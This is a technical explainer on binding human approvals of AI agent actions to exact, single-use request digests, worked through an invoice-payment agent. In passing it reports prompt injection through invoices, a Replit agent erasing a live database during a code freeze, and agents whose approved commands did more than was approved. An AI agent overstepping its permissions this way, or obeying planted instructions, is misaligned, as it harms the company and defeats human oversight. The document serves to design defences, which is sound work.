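# Single-use approvals bound to exact request bytes

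## The stolen agent key and the approval scheme in outline

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as reading mail, editing files or sending instructions to a bank, and the surrounding software carries them out. The agent needs a credential for each outside service, and whoever holds a working credential can do everything the service permits its holder to do. With single-use approvals, the agent can still request a consequential action, but the action runs only if someone else has signed that exact request, and each signature works only once. European banks already apply a similar rule to online payments.

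A company might use an agent to pay supplier invoices. When an invoice for 4,800 euros comes in, the agent matches it with a purchase order and instructs the bank to transfer the money to the supplier's account. In the simplest design, the agent holds an access token for the company's bank account, and the bank executes any transfer request that includes the token.

### Why an agent's credential is worth stealing

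Such a token is a bearer secret, so a service accepts it from anyone who has a copy. In an example from Okta's *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind*, the AI assistant Copilot puts its API token in the header of every request it makes to a protected service. Ganesan (2026), whose *Agent Authenticator* design for hardware-held agent keys is not yet fully implemented, notes that the holder can use such a secret from any machine and for anything it permits. Ganesan explains that agents make this worse than human developers do because their work includes reading text from strangers, such as invoices, which can contain instructions (prompt injection). Agents also start subprocesses that their own safeguards do not observe, and they act faster than anyone can check.

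OAuth, a standard for delegated access, lets a service issue better credentials in the form of short-lived tokens with a limited scope. But Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) explains that not every service supports OAuth. Anthropic released MCP, the Model Context Protocol, in November 2024 to connect language models with tools and data. Because some services lack OAuth, many MCP servers, the programs that link a model with a particular service, ask the user for a long-lived API key. They mostly read the key from a configuration file or an environment variable, where other software on the same machine can often find it.

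Data on how often such secrets leak comes mainly from firms that sell protection against leaks. In August 2025 attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular software build tool. These searched the machines of developers who installed them and uploaded the tokens and keys they found to public repositories on GitHub, the code-hosting site. GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity attack* (2025) reports 2,349 distinct secrets, about half of them still valid when the firm checked. Ganesan and GitGuardian's own summary both say the secrets came from 1,079 developer machines, but that number is an inference from GitGuardian's count of 1,079 repositories containing at least one leaked secret. The next day the attackers used the stolen GitHub tokens to make private repositories public. GitGuardian counted 10,767 of these repositories, while SecurityWeek's *Over 6,700 Private Repositories Made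 Public in Nx Supply Chain Attack* gives a lower figure from another security firm, Wiz.

The usual figure for MCP servers is that 53% rely on static API keys or personal access tokens. It comes from Skverer (2025). *State of MCP Server Security 2025* used a language model to read the README files of 5,205 open-source repositories, which Skverer collected for the security firm Astrix. Only 8.5% used OAuth. The 53% is uncertain because about 30% of the repositories turned out not to contain a real server, and Skverer does not state whether the percentage refers to all 5,205 or to the roughly 3,600 that remained. The model also classed 26.4% of the servers as "unknown" although their README files mentioned credentials, so the true share of static secrets could well be higher.

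The broadest count comes from GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), which reports 28,649,024 newly detected secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025, 34% more than in the year before. This count measures careless publication rather than theft, and the share due to agents is unknown, although GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files. More important to a thief, 64% of the valid secrets that GitGuardian detected in 2022 still worked four years later.

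The damage does not require a thief. UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* describe how a coding agent on the Replit platform erased a live database during a code freeze in July 2025. The freeze consisted of words in the agent's instructions, while the agent's credential still gave it access to the production system. In the invoice example, the bank receives a valid token on a transfer the company did not want, whether a thief has the token, the agent obeys a planted instruction or the agent makes a mistake. Tying a token to one machine's key makes a stolen copy useless, but it does not reduce what the agent itself can do.

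### Hash, signature, authentication code, nonce

The approval scheme relies on a few standard tools, including a cryptographic hash function, which turns bytes of any length into a fixed-length output called a digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit digest. The same bytes always give the same digest, but changing a request from 4,800 euros to 4,801 gives a digest with no visible resemblance to the original. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 digest, so the digest can stand for the whole request.

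A digital signature scheme uses a private key to make signatures and a matching public key to check them. Knowing the public key does not help anyone make a signature, so if a signature over a digest checks out, somebody with access to the private key signed exactly that digest.

A message authentication code does a similar job with one secret key that both sides share. It is simpler and faster, but anyone who can check a code can also make one. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a gateway that checks agents' tool calls, issues each user a key for HMAC, the usual code of this kind. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), a later paper by its author and two colleagues, lists the shared key as a gap in that system because its receipts prove nothing to an outsider. If the company and its finance officer later dispute who released a payment, the company's own server could have produced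 the officer's approval with a shared key, but could not have produced the officer's signature.

A nonce is a value that its issuer uses only once, often a long random number. If the company owes the same supplier 4,800 euros twice, the nonce distinguishes the two approvals.

### Who holds which key

The scheme involves four parties. Kodathala and colleagues define the agent to include the model, its context, its tools, its runtime and the machine it runs on, and they treat all of it as hostile.

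| Party | In the example | Holds | Must not hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | The invoice program and its host | The agent key, with which it identifies itself and submits requests | The approver key, the service credential |
| Gateway | A service on a separate machine | The service credential for the bank; the approver's public key | The approver key |
| Approver | A finance officer with a phone | The approver key, a private signing key | The service credential |
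| Target system | The bank | Its own means of recognising the service credential | The approver key |

Unlike in the simple build, the gateway keeps the bank token, which is now the service credential, and the agent has only a key for submitting requests. *aiAuthZ* describes an optional component of this kind, which fetches the credential for a downstream service only after the gateway has authorised the call. The approver can also be a separate program, as long as it runs where the agent cannot reach it.

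The token may still be a bearer secret after it moves to the gateway, so someone who steals it from there can pay without any approval, as can an agent with a second route to the bank. Kodathala and colleagues assume an honest gateway host and leave out of scope any escape that reaches the target without passing through the gateway, so the builder is responsible for securing the host and blocking other routes. Moving the token still helps because the gateway has a narrow job and need not run a language model or take instructions from the text of an invoice.

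In Ganesan's scheme, the target service itself verifies the approver's signature before it issues a short-lived token. This is stronger because no machine in the middle can pay on its own authority, but the bank would have to support it, whereas a gateway works with banks as they are.

### One invoice through the scheme

The payment of 4,800 euros then takes five steps.

1. **The agent submits.** It identifies itself with the agent key and sends the request: the amount, the currency, the account to debit, the supplier's account and a payment reference.
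2. **The gateway stores and hashes.** It writes the request in its canonical form, the one agreed encoding in which equal requests give equal bytes, stores the result and computes the digest. It adds a nonce and an expiry time.
3. **The approver sees and signs.** The finance officer's phone shows the approval screen, with the amount and the account taken from the stored request. If the officer agrees, the phone signs the digest, the nonce and the expiry time with the approver key.
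4. **The gateway verifies and consumes.** It checks the signature with the approver's public key, compares the digest with that of the stored request and makes sure that the approval has neither expired nor served before. Then it records the approval as used, and this record is irreversible. The step is called consumption.
5. **The gateway executes.** It takes the stored request, attaches the service credential and sends the transfer to the bank.

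Let *r* be the stored request, *C*(*r*) its canonical form and *H* the hash function. The digest is *d* = *H*(*C*(*r*)). The approver returns a signature *s* over the triple (*d*, *n*, *t*), where *n* is the nonce and *t* the expiry time. The gateway runs *r* only if *s* is valid for (*d*, *n*, *t*) under the approver's public key, the clock has not reached *t*, and *n* is not in the list of used nonces. The gateway adds *n* to that list before it runs *r*.

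The agent supplies nothing after the first step. If it resent the request after approval, it could send a different one, and the gateway would have to catch the difference. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for agents in companies, avoids this problem in the same way. The system saves a snapshot of the complete call before it asks for approval and later executes from that snapshot, so no parameter can change in between. The agent receives an identifier for the pending approval and can work on other invoices until the decision comes.

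The facts behind an approval can change even if the request stays the same. In UT Austin's slides, an approval expires after 15 minutes, and immediately before executing the request, the program rechecks the facts the approver relied on. Here that would mean checking that nobody has paid the invoice in the meantime. If something has changed, the program stops and prepares a new request.

The scheme needs no new kind of signing device, because the approver can use a passkey, the login key that many people already have on their phones. A passkey signs a challenge from the service. In both Ganesan's scheme and that of Kodathala and colleagues, this challenge commits to the digest of the action, so the ordinary login signature is also a signature over the request.

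### The precedent in European payment law

European payment law has included the same idea for years under the name of dynamic linking, which the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) requires for remote electronic payments. As the European Banking Authority (EBA) restates the rule, the customer's authentication must include elements that link the transaction to a specific amount and a specific payee. Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017) requires that the payer be told the amount and the payee, and that the authentication code be specific to both. The bank may accept only a code that corresponds to both, and any change to either invalidates the code. Under Article 4, the bank may accept each code only once. If malware replaced the supplier's account number after the finance officer had confirmed the payment, the officer's code would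 no longer match the payment. The regulation doesn't prescribe a technology, but it lists one-time passwords and digital signatures as possible bases for the code.

Gervais's *What proof of human presence must mean* extends the rule to agents. It requires that what the system displayed, what the person confirmed and what will execute all match, and that someone check that they do. Extending the rule this way is reasonable, but the scheme requires more than the law does. Dynamic linking covers only the amount and the payee, which carry most of the risk in a bank transfer. An agent that deletes files or sends mail has neither, so Kodathala and colleagues require the approval to commit to the complete effect. The regulation is also looser for batches, where the code need only be specific to the total and the payees. On that wording, someone could shift money between two suppliers in one batch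 without invalidating the code.

A bank may skip the procedure for remote payments of up to 30 euros within certain cumulative limits, for payees on a list of trusted beneficiaries, and for dedicated corporate payment processes that the authorities consider equally secure. The last exemption may well cover a company's invoice agent. The precedent shows that approvals tied to particular transactions can work in a mass market, but it would be a stretch to infer a legal duty to build agents this way. PSD2 is due to be replaced. The European Parliament has provisionally scheduled its vote on the successor package for 14 December 2026, and according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), most of the new provisions will not apply until late 2028 or 2029.

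### What an approval covers, and two tests

Approval steps are common in agent products; Kodathala and colleagues cite a survey in which 15 of 21 production systems had one. These steps differ greatly in what one approval covers. If the finance officer approves a session, the agent can do anything its tools allow until the session ends. If the officer approves the payment tool, the agent can pay any amount to any account. If the officer approves the exact request, the agent can pay 4,800 euros to this supplier once. UT Austin's slides warn in particular against approving a goal. An officer who approves "Settle this month's invoices" lets the agent choose the accounts and amounts afterwards, even though the goal sounds specific.

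Exact approval requires a human decision every time, so nobody proposes it for everything. Under the scheme in the slides, an agent can read files and run tests without asking, but it needs exact human approval for emails, grades and deployments, and two people or an emergency procedure for anything destructive. A standing grant is an intermediate option that approves later requests within stated limits. In Ganesan's version, the human signs a statement listing the permitted services and actions and an expiry date, and routine calls then need no further approval. Gervais asks that records distinguish standing grants from exact approvals, because nobody has individually reviewed a payment made under last month's grant.

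Kodathala and colleagues reduce this to a two-part criterion. Compromising the agent must not be enough to produce the approval, and the approval must commit to exactly the action that executes.

A mechanism can pass one test and fail the other. If the approver key signs the exact request but is stored on the agent's own machine, the signature covers the right bytes, but whoever controls the agent can produce it. The agent cannot generate a one-time code on the officer's phone, but the code is not tied to any payment, so an agent that obtains it for one transfer can use it for another. The familiar "reply yes to continue" in a chat window fails both tests. Kodathala and colleagues retell a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 red-team study, in which an agent asked twice for confirmation of a destructive reset. Both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who was not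 the agent's owner.

The formal version assumes an honest approver and an attacker who controls everything within the agent's reach. The probability that any request runs without the approver's approval, or a standing grant signed by the approver that covers it, must be negligible, which in cryptography means too small for any feasible number of attempts to matter. A key's location therefore matters more than its type, and a passkey on the agent's host gives no protection against the agent. Kodathala and colleagues call the condition necessary but not sufficient, because the approver can still approve a harmful request that is displayed accurately on the screen. If the invoice is forged and the finance officer approves it, the 4,800 euros are lost even though the scheme passes both tests.

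## Binding an approval to the exact request

An approval commits to an exact action through a digest, and a hash function works on bytes. A payment request, however, is a set of named values, and programs can write the same values down in many ways. In JSON, the text format that most web services use, both of these lines describe a payment of 4,800 euros:

```
{"amount": "4800.00", "currency": "EUR"}
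{"currency":"EUR","amount":"4800.00"}
```

Two encodings of the same request can differ in key order and spacing, in which case SHA-256 gives unrelated digests and the gateway may refuse a payment that the finance officer approved. It is worse for different requests to produce the same bytes, because the officer's signature on one is then valid for the other, which defeats the scheme. A good encoding avoids both errors, but a builder who has to choose should accept some wrongly refused payments.

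### Raw bytes or a canonical form

The simplest method is to hash the bytes exactly as they arrived. JSON Web Signature, a common format for signed data, does something close to this. *RFC 8785* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman) explains that it converts the data into a text encoding with one fixed representation. Hashing the received bytes works well as long as every program passes them on unchanged, but badly when a database stores the parsed values and later writes them out in another order, or when an auditor wants to recompute the digest from a log entry. In AegisAgent (2026), an approval system for agents, client libraries in Python, Go and TypeScript and a gateway in Rust must all compute the same digest for the same action.

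Raw bytes can also be ambiguous. Suppose a request contains the key "amount" twice, first with 4800.00 and then with 48000.00. Some parsers keep the first value and others keep the last. The approval screen could show 4,800 euros while the bank pays 48,000, and the digest would match at every step because the bytes never changed.

The alternative is to parse the request and write it out again under rules that allow only one way to write it. RFC 8785 defines the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS), the most common set of such rules for JSON.

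| Difference | Hash of the raw bytes | Hash of the JCS form |
|---|---|---|
| Key order | Changes the digest | No effect, since JCS sorts the keys at every level; the order of items in a list still counts |
| Whitespace between values | Changes the digest | No effect, since JCS removes it |
| Unicode text | Any difference in bytes changes the digest | JCS unifies escape sequences, but leaves the characters themselves as they are |
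| Numbers | 4800, 4800.0 and 4.8e3 give three digests | All three become 4800, but very long numbers lose digits |
| Duplicate keys | One digest, which two parsers may read as two requests | Forbidden; the gateway must reject the request while parsing it |

The gateway has to catch duplicate keys during parsing because many parsers silently drop one of the two values, leaving no sign of the duplicate in the canonical form.

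The é in a supplier's name can be a single character or an e followed by a combining accent, and the two look identical. JCS gives them different bytes, so an approval for one does not cover the other. Rundgren and colleagues require every program in the chain to preserve text as it is. The digests differ, but the officer cannot tell the two names apart, and that problem has to be solved in the approval screen.

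Numbers are more dangerous because JCS treats each one as a double-precision floating-point value, which holds about 16 significant digits, and writes it the way JavaScript does. The integer 9007199254740993 therefore comes out as 9007199254740992. If a company stores 16-digit account numbers as JSON numbers, two different account numbers can produce the same digest. Rundgren and colleagues require values that do not fit the number type to be written as strings.

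*The Canonical Action Identifier (CAID)* (Schrock, 2026), a proposal for naming agent actions by digest, is stricter. It requires programs to reject any number that has a fractional part or an absolute value above 2^53 − 1, and to represent money only as decimal strings. The strings "1.50" and "1.5" then count as different content, so whoever creates the request must normalise the amount before hashing it, and nobody may normalise it afterwards.

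Even strings are safe only if the parser doesn't convert them. Rundgren and colleagues show a program that converts values as it reads them. It turns the string "055" into the integer 55 and adds milliseconds to a timestamp, so the canonical form no longer matches the original. The program has to compute the hash before it converts the values.

RFC 8785 is an informational document, not an internet standard, but several designs for agent approvals use it. AegisAgent defines its own variant, with rules meant to be precise enough to remove any remaining differences between programming languages.

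### The fields the digest must cover

A canonical encoding protects only what is in the object. Schrock gives the example of a digest over an object that contains only the action "wire". A signature over that digest looks like approval of a transfer, but it doesn't fix the amount, currency or payee.

IETF's *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026) defines an identifier with a similar gap. It is a JCS hash of the agent's identity, the type of action, the required scope and a timestamp, without the arguments. Its purpose is to let two systems match their records of the same decision, and it may be good enough for that. Under an approval, it would allow 4,800 euros to become 48,000. (Both texts are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force and which carry no endorsement.)

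For the invoice agent, the signature has to cover at least the following.

| Field | In the invoice example | What leaving it out allows |
|---|---|---|
| Method | POST, which creates a transfer | A different operation at the same address, such as a cancellation |
| Target | The bank's address for transfers | The same instruction sent to another service, or to the live system after an approval meant for the test system |
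| Body | Amount, currency, supplier's account, payment reference | A change to any of these after the approval |
| Account | The company account to debit | Payment from another company account, such as payroll |
| Agent identity | The invoice agent, as the gateway recognised it | Use of the approval by a different agent |
| Expiry | A quarter of an hour after submission | Use of a forgotten approval months later |
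| Approval identifier | The gateway's number for this pending approval | A signature moved to another pending request with the same content |

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, derive a similar list from a formal model. In their model, a request consists of the agent's identity, the action, the resource, the context, the version of the applicable policy, a nonce and a time. They argue that each binding prevents a different kind of misuse. If a proof omits the agent's identity, another agent can reuse it, and if it omits the request, it can authorise an action that nobody intended.

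The table above omits the policy version, which a company may need depending on its rules. IETF's *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), another Internet-Draft, has the approver sign a reference to the policy and the digest of the action. If the company raises the number of required approvers from one to two, the reference shows which rule the officer signed under. A Go package documented on pkg.go.dev (2026) also binds the approval to one host. This would matter to a company with several gateways, since each might keep its own list of used nonces.

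Published lists of required fields still need checking against each use. Schrock's definition of a payment requires the amount, the currency, a hash of the payee's account and an instruction identifier. It does not require the account to debit, although whoever creates the request may add it. A company with one bank account can leave it out, but a company with a separate payroll account should include it.

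The gateway should fill in the agent's identity and the expiry time itself. It gets the identity from the agent key and can ignore whatever the agent writes about itself.

Extra fields are also a problem because the gateway and the bank may interpret them differently, even though the digest covers them. Kodathala and colleagues therefore give each tool a closed list of typed arguments, and their gateway refuses a request that contains an unknown one. A request may contain at most one amount and one currency, and the gateway never adds amounts up. Otherwise an agent could get a large payment past a check on the total by including a negative second amount.

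### The message the approver signs

With invented account numbers, the invoice request has this canonical form, which is a single line without breaks in reality:

```
{"agent":"invoice-agent","body":{"amount":"4800.00",
"currency":"EUR","debit_account":"ACC-0042",
"payee_account":"ACC-7731","reference":"INV-2093"},
"expires":"2026-10-07T15:15:00Z","method":"POST",
"target":"bank/transfers"}
```

This string is *C*(*r*), with the digest *d* = *H*(*C*(*r*)). The expiry time is now part of the request, and *d* covers it. The phone does not sign *d* directly. In the format that Kodathala and colleagues use, the gateway puts *d* into a second, smaller object and hashes that as well:

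*c* = *H*(*C*({tag, digest: *d*, approval_id: *i*, nonce: *n*, grant_digest: *g*}))

For the invoice, the inner object looks like this, where *d* and *n* stand for the actual values:

```
{"approval_id":"A-5521","digest":d,"grant_digest":null,
"nonce":n,"tag":"INVOICE-APPROVAL-v1"}
```

The phone receives *c* as the challenge for the passkey. Its signature covers *c* and also the web origin that requested it.

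The grant digest *g* is null when the officer approves only this payment. If the officer also agrees to a standing grant for similar payments, *g* is the digest of the grant's terms. Without this field, someone who could alter the gateway's records could attach a standing grant to an ordinary approval, and the signature would still be valid.

The nonce also hides the content. *The NOA Action Digest* (Toraman, 2026), another Internet-Draft, requires the nonce to have at least 128 bits of secure randomness because digests can become public. Without that randomness, someone who knows a company's suppliers and usual amounts could hash likely payments until one matched. In the format above, the nonce goes into *c* but not into *d*, so a company should keep *d* confidential wherever it keeps the payment confidential.

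The tag inside the signed bytes identifies the message's type and version. The officer's key may also sign other things, such as logins, and a gateway that accepts only its own tag will not accept one of these as an approval.

Designers disagree about where a tag belongs. Schrock hashes the request without a prefix so that existing formats can share the same digest, and relies on the action type inside the object, which every verifier has to compare. Toraman adds a prefix, and uses different kinds for values that are only hashed and values that somebody signs, in case another verifier later accepts the hashed bytes as a signed message. Kodathala and colleagues effectively combine the two, with a tag in *c* and none in front of the request. This seems sufficient as long as approver keys never sign *d* alone.

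A builder might be tempted to skip the JSON object and simply join the fields together. Take an amount followed by a reference number:

```
amount 480,  reference 017   ->  480017
amount 4800, reference 17    ->  480017
```

If fields are joined without separators, two different requests can produce the same bytes. An officer who signs one has then also signed the other, which could be for ten times the amount. The same can happen with an approval identifier followed by a nonce if their lengths vary. A comma between the fields helps only if no field can contain a comma. Fixing each field's length or writing the length in front of it works, but named fields in canonical JSON are easier to inspect. They also stop two fields from being swapped unnoticed, which is why Toraman's test data includes a swapped pair.

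*c* fixes the whole request. If two approvals have the same *c*, their inner objects have the same canonical form, because nobody can find two inputs with the same SHA-256 digest. Canonical JSON with a fixed set of string fields can be read in only one way, so the tag, identifier, nonce, grant digest and *d* are all equal. The same reasoning applied to *d* shows that the two requests are equal, unless they contain numbers that JCS rounds, which is one more reason to use strings.

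Kodathala and colleagues used Tamarin to check the protocol built on this message. Tamarin is a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks and can prove that the model has none. They proved that, in the model, a request executes under an approval identifier only if the user's device has signed that request's digest for that identifier. The proof assumes that the agent cannot register its own key as the approver's. When they replaced the message with an approval of the whole session, Tamarin found the expected attack.

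### Running the stored request or accepting it again

After approval, the gateway can execute the request it stored, or the agent can resend the request and the gateway can compare digests. In theory both are safe, because a changed request has a different digest.

But resubmission depends on more parts working correctly. The gateway has to parse and encode a second input, the second encoding has to be byte-identical to the first, and every route to execution has to include the comparison. TYPO3's *ADR-132* (2026) documents a failure to meet the last requirement in the agent functions of TYPO3, a web content management system. One part of the interface had the digest that tied an approval to the reviewed step, but another part that led to the same approval function returned no digest. Kodathala and colleagues also found agent frameworks that execute whatever arguments are present when a paused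 run resumes.

When the gateway runs the stored request, the agent sends back only the approval identifier. Only one encoder is involved, so differences between encoders don't affect execution. The gateway of Kodathala and colleagues works this way. If an agent sends arguments anyway and their digest differs from the stored one, the gateway reports a mismatch and runs nothing.

In the paper's scripted trials, an agent that changed the arguments after approval succeeded every time when the approval covered a whole session or used a one-time code, and never when the approval was bound to the request. This result follows almost by definition, so the trials mainly confirm that the implementation does what the design requires. The gateway adds little delay. On a laptop, it took 3.5 milliseconds to answer a request that needed approval and 3.4 milliseconds to check a passkey approval, excluding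 network time and the officer's reading time.

Google's agent framework rejected all five mismatched confirmations that Kodathala and colleagues sent it, but someone with write access to its session database could still replace the stored arguments. The gateway should therefore recompute *d* from the stored request just before execution and compare it with the digest the officer signed.

A request can also change when a program translates it into the bank's own message format. If the program adds a default, such as an urgent transfer with a fee, the officer has not approved that part. Under Schrock's rule, the executor must either derive the action from the operation it is about to perform or check every important field against an authoritative source. It may not rely on an identifier it is given. For the invoice, the simplest way to follow the rule is to store and hash the finished bank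 message.

Kodathala and colleagues offer a second mode for when the gateway cannot execute the request itself, for instance because a separate service controls the resource. The gateway issues a short-lived signed token that contains the digest, the intended recipient, an expiry time and a single-use identifier. The resource has to compare the digest with the request it receives, so all the requirements of resubmission apply again. A builder needs this mode only where the gateway cannot hold the service credential.

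### What existing mechanisms bind

A company may already use a standard that binds part of a request. DPoP is an extension of OAuth in which the client signs a small proof with its own key for every call. HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421) let a sender sign chosen parts of a web request, including a Content-Digest header with a hash of the body. Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396) let an OAuth client ask for a structured permission, such as one payment to one payee, instead of a broad scope.

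Two other designs are for agents. In the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in 2025, a user signs mandates for purchases. ADR 0030, an architecture decision record in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit accepted in June 2026, specifies approvals bound to an action.

| Mechanism | Who confirms | What it binds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPoP | The client, with its own key | Method, address without its query part, time, proof identifier, access token | The body; any approval by someone else |
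| HTTP Message Signatures with Content-Digest | Whoever holds the signing key | The parts the signer lists, with the body as raw bytes | The body, if Content-Digest is not on the list |
| Rich Authorization Requests | The authorisation server, usually after the user consents | The permission's details, such as amount and payee | Reuse of the token, unless the service prevents it; a signature by the user |
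| AP2 mandates | The user | A specific cart, or limits for later purchases | Actions other than purchases; the running total of a budget |
| ADR 0030 | The toolkit, which records the approver's decision | The digest of the complete action | A signature by the approver; identical floating-point encoding in other languages |

DPoP and HTTP Message Signatures operate on the actual web request, but the agent's own software normally does the signing, so whoever controls the agent can sign any request. If the officer's phone instead made the HTTP signature over the method, target and Content-Digest, the result would be close to the scheme described here, with the drawbacks of using raw bytes.

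Rich Authorization Requests can work with a separate approval on the user's phone, through an OpenID standard called CIBA. Kodathala and colleagues point out that this produces a bearer token and that the details come from the system that made the request. According to the August version of the IETF draft on authorisation receipts, transaction tokens identify a piece of software and attestation tokens provide evidence that a machine can be trusted, but neither records a person's approval of one exact action.

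AP2 did well when Kodathala and colleagues attacked it. It stores the amount in a single integer field, so there is no second amount to cancel the first, and it matches payees by identifier rather than display name. A spending limit across several purchases works only if the developer stores what the agent has already spent. Without that record, two payments that each fit within the budget both go through, even if their total exceeds it.

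They call ADR 0030's implementation the strongest outside design they tested. Changing the action after approval caused a digest mismatch, as did adding another recipient in an inconspicuous field. The specification also says that a language model's output doesn't count as human approval.

Its known weakness is number formatting. ADR 0030 specifies RFC 8785, but the project documents that its code writes floating-point numbers in Python's format. For example, Python writes the float 4800.0 as 4800.0, whereas RFC 8785 requires 4800. Kodathala and colleagues tried five sample values, three of which would give a different digest in a verifier written in another language.

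This error causes the verifier to refuse a valid approval, but it doesn't let a signature cover a second request, so it fails closed. It could still stop payments in a company that runs a Python gateway and a Java verifier. Writing amounts as strings prevents the error.

### The same bytes with a different effect

Suppose the invoice request named the payee by supplier number, and the gateway looked up the account when it sent the payment. Somebody who changed the account number in the supplier's record after the approval would redirect the money, and the request, digest and signature would all remain valid.

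The problem is worse for coding agents because a short command can start other programs that don't appear in its text. Wang (2026) tested one coding agent and found that in 9 of 20 runs, an approved and unchanged command did more than the approval covered (*Approval Laundering*, working draft).

Wang writes the effect of a call as *E*(*c*, *σ*), where *c* is the call (not the signed message from above) and *σ* is the state of the environment at the time of the call. A signature over the call does not fix *σ*, so the effect can still vary. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández also distinguish binding a request from binding its execution, and regard the second as an open problem. Toraman notes that matching digests are not evidence that anything was executed.

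A builder can narrow the gap by making the request depend less on its surroundings, first by resolving references before hashing. The gateway replaces the supplier number with the account number, a mailing list with its current members, and a relative file path with an absolute one. Kodathala and colleagues also resolve symbolic links (file names that point to other files) if the gateway's own machine executes the request. In their trials, attacks that redirected such a link after approval always succeeded against unbound approvals and never succeeded against designs that bound the request.

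Resolved values are safe only if the gateway also uses them when it executes the request. Kodathala and colleagues reduce web addresses to scheme, host, port and path before hashing. If a gateway hashed the reduced address but called the original one, the approval would not cover the rest of the address. Calling the reduced address avoids this, but the gateway then has to pass any query values as separate arguments.

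If the officer relied on something that can't be written into the request, the request can include an identifier of its state at the time. For the invoice, this could be the digest of the PDF and the version number of the supplier's record. UT Austin's slides give a fuller example of a program that publishes a quiz. The program checks the hash of the quiz file, the current version of the code and the list of recipients. It also checks that no student has attempted the quiz and that nobody has published it yet.

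The record could still change in the short interval between this check and the execution. The target system can prevent this by comparing the version and making the change in one step. Many web services support this through conditional requests, which fail if the record's version is newer than the one the sender specified. If the bank doesn't offer this, the gateway can at least lock its own supplier record until the payment has been sent.

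Commands that run code also need a fixed environment. The gateway can start the command in a fresh container and include the container image's digest in the request. Scripts that the project attaches to ordinary commands should be disabled or included in the approved content. This setup takes work to maintain, and a build that downloads packages still depends on external sources unless the request also pins the package versions. A fixed environment adds much less for a bank transfer with a resolved account number.

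### Tests for the binding

The tests should run against the complete gateway and read the result from a mock bank. Kodathala and colleagues likewise judged success from a ledger of simulated resources, never from what the agent reported. A useful set for the invoice agent would be:

- **The approved request runs.** The mock bank receives 4,800 euros for the right account. Without this case, a gateway that refused everything would pass all the others.
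- **Harmless differences disappear.** Reordered keys and extra spaces give the same digest in every language the company uses. RFC 8785 includes sample numbers and a sorting example with accented letters and an emoji, which catch most faulty encoders.
- **Every field counts.** The test changes one field at a time after approval, including the debit account, the expiry time and the approval identifier, and the gateway refuses each version.
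- **Different messages stay different.** This covers swapped fields, the value true against the string "true", and the 480017 pair from above.
- **Malformed requests fail early.** The gateway rejects duplicate keys, invalid Unicode, unknown fields, a missing amount and a second amount before it asks the officer for anything.
- **No entry point skips the check.** The test repeats the substitution through the web interface, the programming interface and any resume function, and also by editing the stored request directly. TYPO3's defect would have shown up here.
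- **A change of state stops the payment.** The test edits the supplier's record, or redirects a link in a file path, between approval and execution. The gateway either pays the account the officer approved or refuses and asks for a new approval.

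## Making each approval work only once

Verifying a digital signature gives the same result every time, and a copy of an approval, nonce included, passes the check just as the original does. Because using an approval does not change it, the gateway has to record each use and consult that record whenever it receives an approval.

In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested token reuse with a simulated approval service. When the service checked only the signature on a single-use token, both attempts to reuse a spent token succeeded. When it also kept a list of spent tokens, it refused every attempt. The sample is tiny, but the result is expected because using a token doesn't invalidate its signature. When Kodathala and colleagues removed the step that consumes an approval from their Tamarin model, the proof of single use failed, but the proofs about what the officer had signed still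 held. A system can therefore bind approvals to requests correctly and still accept the same approval twice.

### The states of an approval

The outline of the scheme used a list of spent nonces. Giving each approval a row with a status in the gateway's database is simpler in practice. It is also safer, because the gateway refuses any approval whose identifier has no row, whereas losing an entry from a list of spent nonces makes the old approval work again.

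| Status | Meaning | Possible next status |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | The gateway has stored the request and is waiting for the officer | Approved, denied, expired |
| Approved | The gateway has verified the officer's signature | Consumed, expired |
| Consumed | The gateway has committed the approval to one execution | None |
| Denied | The officer has refused | None |
| Expired | Time ran out before the approval was used | None |

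The Internet-Draft on EP authorisation receipts, whose full citation is Schrock (2026), in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, has almost the same states and calls the consumed state "committed". No transition may leave a final state. Schrock also has the approver sign a denial, which makes a refusal as attributable as an approval. (A standing grant needs a counter of uses instead of a single consumed status.)

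"Consumed" means that nobody can use the approval for another payment, whether or not the first one went through. The row therefore needs a second field for the outcome, which starts as unknown and later changes to paid or rejected.

### Two workers and one approval

A busy gateway runs several workers, copies of the same program that handle requests in parallel. Suppose each worker reads the approval's status, pays if it is "approved", and then writes "consumed". If the agent repeats its call because the first response is slow, two workers can handle approval A-5521 at once.

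| Step | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads "approved" | | 0 euros |
| 2 | | Reads "approved" | 0 euros |
| 3 | Sends the transfer | | 4,800 euros |
| 4 | | Sends the transfer | 9,600 euros |
| 5 | Writes "consumed" | Writes "consumed" | 9,600 euros |

Writing "consumed" before paying does not fix this, because both workers can still read the status before either of them writes. The check and the change have to be one indivisible operation, which databases offer as a conditional update:

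```
rows = UPDATE approvals
       SET status = 'consumed', outcome = 'unknown'
       WHERE id = 'A-5521'
         AND status = 'approved'
         AND expires_at > database_time()

if rows == 1:  pay(stored_request, key = 'A-5521')
else:          return the current status and outcome
```

The database lets only one worker change the row at a time. The first worker's update changes one row, so that worker pays. When the second worker's update runs, the status is already "consumed", so it changes no rows and that worker does not pay. Kodathala and colleagues use the same kind of atomic step in their gateway.

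The update has to go to the primary database, because a copy may lag behind. The worker also has to wait until the database has permanently saved the change before it contacts the bank. If the worker held the transaction open during the bank call and the connection broke, the database would undo the update and the approval would return to "approved", even though the bank might already have paid.

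### What a crash leaves behind

If the gateway crashes before consuming the approval, the row's status is still "approved" and the bank has received nothing. Any worker can start again if the approval has not expired.

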